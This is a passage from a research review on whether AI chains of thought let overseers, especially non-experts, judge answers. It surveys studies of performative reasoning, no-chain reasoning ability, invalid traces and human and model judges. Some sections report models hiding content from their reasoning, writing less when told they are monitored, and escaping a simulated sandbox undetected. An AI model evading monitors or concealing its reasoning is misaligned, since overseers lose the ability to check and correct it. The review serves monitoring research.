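Xin's experiment provides limited evidence about real chains of thought, for two reasons. First, the prompt dictated the format through three worked examples, and the Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode switched off, so they had no freedom over what to write. Second, none of the models returned to the correct arrangement in more than 6% of the edited problems, so a single error usually led to a wrong answer. Reasoning models often reconsider a step or start again, which gives them more chances to catch an error.

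### Answers that arrive before the reasoning ends

A model could also depend on only the first half of its chain. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find the step at which the answer is effectively fixed, testing nine open models on seven benchmarks.

Their main tool was the logit lens. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and normally only the output of the last layer becomes a prediction of the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough reading of the answer towards which the model is already leaning. The researchers treated the model as committed at a given step if this reading gave the right answer a probability above 30%. They then checked whether the right answer had appeared in the text by that step:

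alignment = steps at which the internal reading and the text agree / all steps.

Suppose a chain has ten steps, the model commits to an answer at the second, and the answer appears in the text only at the tenth. The reading and the text agree only at the first step, when neither has the answer, and at the tenth, when both do, so alignment is 20%.

The average was 61.9%, but the figure depended heavily on the benchmark. Across the nine models, it averaged about 27% on ProsQA, a planning test, 75% on a test of tracking shuffled objects that resembles Xin's boxes, and 78% on GPQA Diamond. The high GPQA score may partly reflect wrong answers, since small models get many of its questions wrong. The measure tracks only the right answer, so if a model never finds it, neither the internal reading nor the text will contain it, and the two will agree throughout. The score therefore does not establish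 that the text shows most accurately when a model reaches its answer on expert-level science, where an overseer without the expertise most needs that information.

Of the 168,302 disagreements, 58.0% were what Li and colleagues call "confabulated steps", in which the internal reading barely changes while the model goes on writing what looks like deliberation. In one GPQA example, Qwen3.5-9B settled on an answer by the second step but continued to explore alternatives in the text. In 314 chains that the team examined more closely, the committed answer never changed during such steps. This is not very surprising, because a step counts as confabulated only if the reading hardly changes. Replacing the text of these steps was a better check, and it changed final accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

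Training for reasoning did not clearly improve alignment. The team compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. Alignment barely changed at 7 billion parameters, rose from 50% to 56% at 14 billion and fell from 66% to 56% at 32 billion.

A chain with low alignment can still be useful to the model. Li and colleagues found that chains tended to raise accuracy most in the settings where alignment was lowest. But such a chain can mislead a reader. A model may write that it will check its result, consider two objections and confirm the answer, and the reader may take the passage as independent support. If the answer was already fixed, the objections may have had no chance of changing it. The wording does not show when the answer became fixed, and a reader who does not know the subject has even less evidence to judge by.

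### Why hard problems should force the work into the text

Xin's boxes also illustrate the main theoretical reason for expecting a chain to carry real information. The argument has four steps:

1. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before it must produce a token.
2. Some problems need a longer sequence than this, with each operation using the result of the one before.
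3. A model can get past the limit by writing down an intermediate result and starting the next round of computation from it.
4. So when a model solves a problem that is too long to do internally, some of the intermediate results must have passed through the text.

Theoretical work since 2023 supports the first three steps, according to Xin, and the boxes show the limit in models of up to 14 billion parameters. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models therefore struggle to evade monitors when a task makes the chain of thought necessary. On MonitorBench, a benchmark that Xin also cites (Wang and colleagues, 2026), monitors likewise did better when the decisive factors shaped the intermediate reasoning than when they affected only the final answer.

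The necessity argument applies to problems that need many dependent steps, which are not always the problems that people find hard. Tracking sixty swaps of four boxes takes many such steps, but a child with a pencil can do it. Only a biochemist may be able to answer a question about an obscure enzyme, yet a model that has learned the fact can recall it almost at once. The expertise gap often comes from missing knowledge of this sort. The argument then gives an overseer little assurance, because the model doesn't need to work in the text.

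Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, a person may not be able to use that text. The model only has to write enough to continue its own work. It can record intermediate results in a shorthand people can't read, or write out a complete calculation without explaining why it chose one approach over another. Pfau and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can do some of their computation over meaningless filler tokens, so a model may need the extra tokens and still put nothing informative in them.

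### The shrinking range of problems that need written working

The limit in the first step is rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, has tracked it along with other properties that help people monitor models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of these properties are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the abstract of the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

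AISI tested how well models reason without a chain of thought by having them answer mathematics problems with no written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not of how long the models took.

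Other researchers had found a steady but slower rise. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Gould, Ward and colleagues, reports that the length of task that models can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. The paper measures length by how long the task takes a person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. It draws on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning as well as mathematics. At one doubling a year, the move from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months. The two studies used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of the earlier trend.

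OpenAI has investigated what causes the rise. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) considers two abilities that affect how much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought, solving problems without one and controlling what it contains. The first improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction makes models more capable, so ordinary progress also improves the ability to reason without writing. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence for the link and calls on all the leading developers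 to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done.

Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes of architecture have the same effect. Draganover points to a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before producing a token. If the report is right, the model can do more operations in sequence between tokens, so by the first step of the necessity argument, it can do much more work without writing it down.

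In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' lack of control over their chains of thought as reassuring. The company's November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. AISI likewise found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use, without such instructions.

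Pachocki and colleagues reasonably call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing may still use its chain of thought when it has one. But for any problem below that limit, the overseer can no longer argue that the model must have done the work in the text because it couldn't have solved the problem otherwise. Many questions that a layperson would ask a specialist take the specialist less than 40 minutes. Long proofs, large programs and investigations lasting days are still far above the limit, and AISI thinks monitoring remains useful where misbehaviour would require long reasoning.

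An overseer can watch a model's actions instead of reading its chain of thought, but this has also become harder. AISI tested a monitor that saw only actions while models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions.

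OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. A chain of thought that is informative in an unmonitored test could therefore be less informative in use, when the model knows it is being monitored.

### Can readers see which steps mattered?

Even when a model does its work in the text, a reader may misjudge which parts it used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using 15 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each solved all 15, producing 30 chains of thought in total.

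The researchers treated each sentence as a step. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they removed the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later one again. If the new version meant something different, they counted the earlier sentence as having mattered. They always took the model's most probable next token, so that random variation could not change the result. A language model rated how similar the old and new sentences were from 0 to 10. The researchers counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with every rating.

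They then wrote 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a chain up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which would change the target if removed. The participant also saw the beginning of the sentence the model would have written instead. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. The best performers earned a bonus. Participants typically spent 44 seconds on a question.

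One question concerned James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. These were the options:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a proposal to understand the components first

Most readers would probably choose B, because it contains the fact that the target repeats. The right answer was C. Without that sentence, the model would have started by considering what to find.

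Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Based on the spread of the scores, the true average for such people on these questions is probably between 27% and 31%, slightly better than chance. They picked the sentence that mattered 29% of the time and any given sentence that didn't matter about 24% of the time. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so a reader's belief that a step was important is very weak evidence that it was.

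Participants with a scientific or technical education did no better than the others, scoring 28% against 30%. Higher degrees, frequent use of AI, familiarity with reasoning text and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Agreement among participants was also a weak guide to the right answer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time.

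Participants scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's chains (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%). The Qwen3 score is below chance, which suggests that something in those chains drew readers towards the wrong sentence.

The problems were easy for educated adults, so ignorance of the subject cannot explain the failure. A mathematician would know that James runs 540 metres a week but would have no obvious advantage in guessing what Qwen3 would have written without a particular "Hmm". The result suggests that knowing the subject would not be enough for an overseer who wants to understand how a model reached its answer.

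### What does deleting a sentence measure?

It is less clear that Levy and colleagues measured what readers mean when they say a step mattered. In the sprint example, sentence B states the 60 metres, but so does the problem. If B is deleted, the model can take the number from the problem and write the same target sentence. The deletion test then counts B as irrelevant, although the model may well have used it when it was there. Chains of thought constantly repeat themselves, and when a fact appears twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so the test would count both as irrelevant.

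Sentence C has the opposite problem. Removing it changes what the model writes next, but perhaps only by changing the order in which the model goes through the problem. Readers who ask which step mattered usually mean which one supported the conclusion. The model would very probably reach 540 metres without the "Hmm", so C did not matter by that standard.

Always taking the most probable token removes random variation, but it can make small influences look decisive. If the model gives one opening word a probability of 41% and another 40%, almost any deletion could switch the model's choice and change the whole sentence that follows. Drawing many continuations with and without a given sentence would show how much its removal shifted the probabilities. Deletion also did badly when Angdembay and colleagues compared it with human labels of faithfulness.

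The participants failed even though the question was defined for them. The instructions told them to pick the sentence whose removal would make the model produce a different target, and the hint showed them how the new sentence began. But nobody established how well the question can be answered from the text alone, for example by giving it to another language model. If the influence of a "Hmm" depends on details of the model that leave no trace in the text, no reader could do much better than the participants did.

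The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. People cannot predict from reading a chain how the model would have continued if one sentence had been missing. They may still be able to follow the argument and see which facts support which conclusions, but the study did not test this. An overseer who needs to know whether the model relied on a particular step would do better to change the step and run the model again than to reread the chain. This requires access to the raw chain but no knowledge of the subject.

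## Do sound steps and right answers go together?

Even if an overseer knew that a chain of thought recorded exactly what the model did, the reasoning could still be wrong. A derivation is valid if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. A valid derivation ends in a right answer, but a model can also reach a right answer through an invalid derivation.

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 in each number, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. Crossing out the 3s in 13/39 would give 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3.

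Invalid reasoning can also look convincing and end in a wrong answer. Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. A model writes that the average of 30 and 60 is 90 / 2 = 45, so the car averaged 45 km/h. A reader who checks the arithmetic will find no mistake. But the car took two hours to go and one to return, so it averaged 120 / 3 = 40 km/h. Both of these chains could be faithful.

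### Problems that a program can check step by step

Most chains are too loosely worded for a program to check. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this by using iGSM, a generator of artificial school mathematics problems that records which quantities each step needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. Every result is the remainder after division by 23:

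1. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
2. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
3. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
4. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The checking program accepts a chain only if each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes, the arithmetic is right, and the chain ends with the quantity asked for. If a model used the number of manatees in step 3 instead of the number of salivary glands, it would still answer 14, because both numbers are 21, but the program would reject the chain.

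The researchers trained a small model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, showing it only valid chains. At 15 operations, it answered 98.8% of new problems correctly, and only 0.5% of its right answers came with an invalid chain. At 23 operations, the hardest level, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid chains. In just over half of these invalid chains, a reader could find an error only by comparing the chain with the problem.

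Most of the answers in this group were correct by coincidence. Usually the model picked a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value, or the error disappeared when a later step multiplied it by zero. Such coincidences are much more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros, so the 31.6% is not a reliable estimate for other kinds of problem.

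In the same data, a valid chain is also a very good sign of a right answer. At 23 operations, 1,626 of the 2,376 right answers had valid chains (68%), compared with 109 of the 1,720 wrong ones (6%), a likelihood ratio of about 11. Learning that a chain was valid would raise confidence in the answer from 58% to 94%. The 109 exceptions exist because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not how the step combines them. An overseer who could check validity would therefore learn a great deal, but checking it took a program with a complete map of each problem.

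### Training on damaged chains

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged chains. For some models, they turned the opening sentences of each chain into a jumble of words and numbers. For others, they swapped in chains from unrelated problems. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Chains used in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
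|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Models trained on scrambled openings learned to write scrambled openings, so none of their chains passed the check. Light scrambling did not reduce their accuracy, which shows that a chain can help a model without being a valid derivation. This does not show that the content is irrelevant, because the scrambled text still contained the right names and numbers, and the sentences after it were intact. Heavier scrambling clearly reduced accuracy, and chains from unrelated problems were no better than no chain at all.

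A chain with no unnecessary steps can also mislead. The model trained on valid chains almost never included such steps, and earlier researchers had taken their absence as a sign of planning. But when Puduppully and colleagues kept a problem's text and asked about a different quantity, the model sometimes added steps that only the original question needed. It had avoided unnecessary steps partly because of how the training questions were posed.

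Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments with mazes in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). Their models wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path through a 30-by-30 grid. One model solved 79.9% of new mazes of the type it had trained on, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with valid chains. In a separate test with mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, the model solved 16.2% of the hardest ones, and only about half of those correct paths came with valid chains.

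Reinforcement learning sometimes widened the gap between right answers and valid reasoning. It raised one model's success rate from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with valid chains fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model's chains stayed about 98% valid on familiar mazes. Rewarding right answers therefore sometimes makes the reasoning worse, but not always.

Models trained on chains from unrelated mazes solved 83.3% of familiar mazes, compared with 10.0% for models trained without chains. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this differs from their own result because harder school problems need more steps in sequence, whereas the new mazes only changed the layout of a fixed grid. Their explanation fits the argument that a model must work through a problem in its text only when the problem needs many dependent steps.

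### Chains that teach models but tire readers

Two papers by the same team compare what helps a model with what people find clear. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models to answer questions about a list of facts. One question asked where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was employed by Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A Llama model deliberately trained on incorrect chains of thought cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, then correctly answered that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia.

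In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the team also trained models on four kinds of text: DeepSeek-R1's raw chains, summaries of them, post-hoc explanations, and short, correct chains that a program assembled from the facts. The raw chains produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. The team then had 100 people rate the texts on a five-point scale, with each group of 25 rating one kind. When asked whether they could follow every step without confusion, people gave the raw chains 3.46, the summaries 4.54 and the assembled chains 4.84. They also found the raw chains far more mentally demanding.

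Participants even reported fewer gaps in the summaries (4.54) than in the raw chains (3.33), although each summary was under 100 words and could only leave things out. The study did not test whether readers could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the raw chains came from questions that R1 had answered correctly. But it suggests that readers' sense of completeness depends more on presentation than on content.

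### From small models to frontier ones

The iGSM models had 124 million parameters and the maze models about 380 million. Each learned a single kind of problem in a rigid format. Frontier models are much larger, train on many subjects, and can notice an error and go back. Puduppully and colleagues accept that their percentages do not carry over to frontier models. These studies also do not independently confirm one another, because they all share an author, Subbarao Kambhampati, who argues that researchers should stop treating chains as records of thought.

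Every researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) agreed that negative findings about models, especially small open ones, may not hold for the latest products. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck dismissed some well-known criticisms from Apple as the result of a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

But larger models have shown the same kind of failure. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0%. These results are out of date, since models have now won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark the whole argument, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved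 a famous open problem.

*QEDBench* (2026) covers somewhat later models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Experts who graded these models' university-level proofs found many that were well structured and plausible but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps. This was common in analysis, where average marks were high but fewer proofs passed a strict standard. The small-model experiments show that right answers and valid steps don't always occur together, even when a model has no incentive to deceive. Finding out how often this happens in the newest models would require testing them directly.

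### What the surface of a chain gives away

An overseer who cannot check a chain's validity may still notice how long it is, how often the model hesitates, or whether the steps contradict each other. Researchers usually measure how useful such signs are with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher on the sign than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If three right answers score 9, 7 and 4 and two wrong ones score 6 and 2, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

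The table converts three values into confidence for a model that is right 80% of the time. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that the reader calls a chain good if it scores above the midpoint between the two peaks.

| AUROC | Likelihood ratio of a good chain | Confidence after a good chain | Confidence after a bad chain |
|---|---|---|---|
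| 0.55 | 1.2 | 82% | 78% |
| 0.74 | 2.1 | 89% | 66% |
| 0.88 | 3.9 | 94% | 50% |

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, tested whether wording alone could predict whether an answer was correct. They counted features such as length, hedges ("maybe"), connectives ("therefore"), second thoughts ("wait"), digits and repeated phrases, and trained a simple classifier on the counts. They did this for three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after several kinds of further training. On mathematics questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. For one model, Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.67 to 0.74 after training that rewarded the model for giving reasons that supported its answer. On medical questions, the range was only 0.50 to 0.61, with many values near 0.55.

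Medicine is closer to the usual case of an overseer who lacks expertise, because a model that recalls a drug's effect incorrectly can write about it as fluently as one that recalls it correctly. The classifier also learned from answers already marked right or wrong, which a reader may not have.

#### Length and hesitation

Response length is often the strongest single clue to whether an answer is right. *Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that accuracy falls steadily as responses get longer. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), length alone reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. In all eight models tested, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when the researchers moved to a different kind of question. *U-Space* (2026) finds that the lengths for right and wrong answers overlap too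 much to tell from length whether a particular answer is right.

A long chain may simply mean that the problem is hard. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), models wrote somewhat more on puzzles that took people longer, though the correlation was weak (0.16 to 0.30). Even this link can disappear on unfamiliar problems. In Valmeekam's experiment, chain length closely followed the difficulty of familiar mazes but was unrelated to the difficulty of a new type.

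Hesitation is harder to interpret. *Know When to Stop* found more unproductive second-guessing in wrong chains than in right ones of similar length, so across many chains it gives some information about whether the answers are right. But *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were common both before and after a model had settled on its answer.

#### Answers that do not follow from the text

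Sometimes a reader can see that the answer does not follow from the chain. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examines 697 wrong answers to problems with whole-number solutions. In 434 of them (62%), the number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some chains described a procedure without carrying it out, some broke off, and some contradicted their own answer. Others gave a number before counting anything and then "confirmed" it.

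A patient layperson could spot many of these failures. How useful they are as a warning depends on how often right answers also lack a source in the text. The experiments with mazes and school problems suggest that this may be common on hard problems.

#### Agreement between repeated runs

An overseer can ask a model the same question several times without knowing the subject. An answer that the model gives in seven of eight runs is more likely to be right than one that wins by three to two. In *TrAC* (2026), agreement across eight runs predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.88, well above most of the results for wording. Asking the model how confident it is can also help. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.85 for the confidence that AI agents stated at the end of long tasks.

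Running a model several times catches errors that vary from run to run, but not a mistake it makes consistently. If a model has a 90% chance of averaging the two speeds in the car problem, all eight runs will agree on the wrong answer, 45 km/h, about 43% of the time, and that answer will almost always win the vote. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave the same wrong answer when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes this problem.

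Using different models helps only if they work separately. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave five open models 100 medical calculations. The models agreed 25% of the time when they worked without a chain, and up to 66% of the time when they all received the same chain with any stated answer removed. Average accuracy with a shared chain never exceeded 40%, so at least 26 of those 66 percentage points must have been agreement on a wrong answer. An overseer who wants a second opinion should give the second model the question without the first model's reasoning.

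### Do chains help other models judge an answer?

An overseer might instead ask another model to read the chain and decide whether the answer is right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by showing judges the same answers with and without their chains. Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table converts the results into the shares of right and wrong answers that the judges accepted.

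| Judge | Right answers accepted, without → with chain | Wrong answers accepted, without → with chain | Likelihood ratio, without → with chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94% → 94% | 58% → 74% | 1.6 → 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

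The chains led the weaker judges to accept more wrong answers. Claude and DeepSeek rejected more wrong answers when they saw the chains, but they also rejected many more right ones. One chain wrongly placed Green Day's song "21 Guns" on the album *American Idiot*, then gave a consistent account of the wrong woman in the video. A judge that does not know which album the song is on has little reason to doubt the rest of the chain.

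A judge can also seem to improve while getting worse at catching errors. On easy school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were right, reading the chains raised Qwen3-8B's rate of correct verdicts from 75% to 95%. The rate rose because the model accepted almost every answer, including 87% of the wrong ones, up from 40%.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after reading them. Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were unchanged. When the same kind of statement was placed at the end of the chain, the rate fell only to 39%.

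The judges had to give a verdict without first writing out any reasoning. Newer models may do better, and human non-experts may respond differently. But an overseer who plans to use a model judge can run the same comparison on questions with known answers. If reading the chains makes the judge accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, the overseer should hide the chains from it.

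## Can non-experts tell right answers from wrong ones by reading the reasoning?

When Tu and colleagues showed chains of thought to model judges, the weak judges accepted more wrong answers, and some strong judges rejected more of both the right and wrong answers. To test people, a researcher needs readers who cannot check the answer themselves, because anyone who can solve the problem has little use for the explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) designed their experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* around this requirement.

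### An exam beyond the readers

They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges and had DeepSeek-R1 answer them. The participants were high school graduates who knew the basics of these subjects but were unlikely to solve problems at this level. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a base payment of $3. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different:

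- the answer alone;
- the answer and R1's raw chain;
- the answer and a summary of the chain, written by GPT-4o-mini;
- the answer and a post-hoc explanation of why it was right, written by another DeepSeek model;
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, written by that same second model.

The table shows how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. The last two columns apply these rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

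| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Chance that an accepted answer is right | Chance that a rejected answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 91% | 89% |
| Raw chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 93% | 83% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 92% | 86% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 92% | 85% |
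| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 93% | 85% |

If a reader accepts such a model's answer after reading the raw chain, the chance that it is right rises only from 90% to 93%. If the reader rejects the answer, the chance falls only to 83%.

Suppose this reader judges 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right. They accept 675 right answers and 54 wrong ones, and reject 225 right answers and 46 wrong ones. Their verdicts are correct 72% of the time, whereas someone who accepted everything without reading would be correct 90% of the time. If the reader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers stay the same, their verdicts are more accurate than accepting or rejecting everything only when the model is right between about 42% and 65% of the time. Below that range, rejecting every answer would be more accurate, and above it, accepting every answer would be.

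Reading the reasoning may still help an overseer decide which answers to send to an expert. The 271 answers this reader rejects include 46 of the 100 wrong ones, while 271 picked at random would include about 27.

### Are chains "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues describe raw chains and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. Their figures for the raw chain do not support this. Seeing the chain raised participants' acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 75.0%, while their acceptance of wrong answers barely changed, from 54.2% to 54.0%. The one-sided explanation fits the description a little better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by about 14.

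They also write that raw chains and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their table shows the opposite. Of the answers that participants accepted, 47.3% were wrong when they saw only the answer, 41.9% when they saw the raw chain and 43.9% when they saw the one-sided explanation. These percentages are high mainly because half of all the answers were wrong. Participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers with or without a chain.

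The results do not establish that chains are useful either. The share of correct judgments rose from 53.8% with the answer alone to 60.4% with the raw chain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the 6.6-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgments, which may resemble one another. The data are therefore compatible both with the chain slightly lowering accuracy and with it raising accuracy by 16 points.

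There is better evidence that participants who saw a chain of thought had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones, a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. "Persuasive and slightly informative" would be a better summary, although a larger study might change it.

### Readers who said they could not solve the problem

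Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The third group is the closest match to an overseer who does not know the subject. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the raw chain and 46.7% with the answer alone. Their accuracy was nearly as high with summaries (57.0%) and with arguments for and against (56.7%) as with the chain, but only 51.2% with the one-sided explanation.

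This suggests that chains help, but part of the 12-point gap comes from the unusually low 46.7% without them. Guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so the low figure probably reflects some bad luck. Each figure is also based on only part of a group's 200 judgments.

Summaries were less useful to people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. Those participants scored 51.8% with a summary, compared with 61.7% with the raw chain and 64.0% with arguments for and against. Commercial users can usually see a summary at most, so this result deserves a larger test.

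All the participants had studied science at school, including those who said they couldn't solve a problem. Palod and colleagues chose them because they expected a complete outsider to find every explanation equally opaque. One problem was to integrate *x*² cos *x* / (1 + *e*ˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. A school leaver who cannot do this may still recognise an integral, follow some of the algebra and notice if a sign changes for no reason. Someone who does not know what an integral is could check much less of the reasoning, and the experiment did not test such people.

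### Feeling that one understands

Participants also said that the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the raw chains. A reader should want almost the reverse ranking, because the second model that wrote the one-sided explanations was given only the question and R1's answer, with no information about how R1 had reached it.

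This feeling was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The published percentages imply that participants found the raw chain helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. They accepted 87% of the answers whose chain they found helpful, including about 43 of the 51 wrong ones.

Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the chain unhelpful (66.7% correct) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). They became more suspicious, which helped because half of the answers were wrong. Suspicion would help much less with a better model. If a model were right 90% of the time, an answer with a chain that readers found unhelpful would still have an 87% chance of being right. Readers' sense that they followed the model's reasoning also deserves little weight, since Levy and colleagues found that people could barely tell which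 sentences in a chain had influenced later ones.

### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, which they call the only format that genuinely helps people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With this format, participants accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9%. But they also accepted fewer right answers, so they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as with the raw chain. The 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted is also within sampling error.

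R1's answer to the integral, π²/4 − 2, was right. The argument for it used the function's symmetry to simplify the integral, then worked out the result. The argument against it was only that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get a sign wrong in a later step. A mathematician would see at once that none of this had happened. A reader who cannot do the integral might notice that every objection is hypothetical and be reassured, or might see the list of possible errors and doubt a correct answer.

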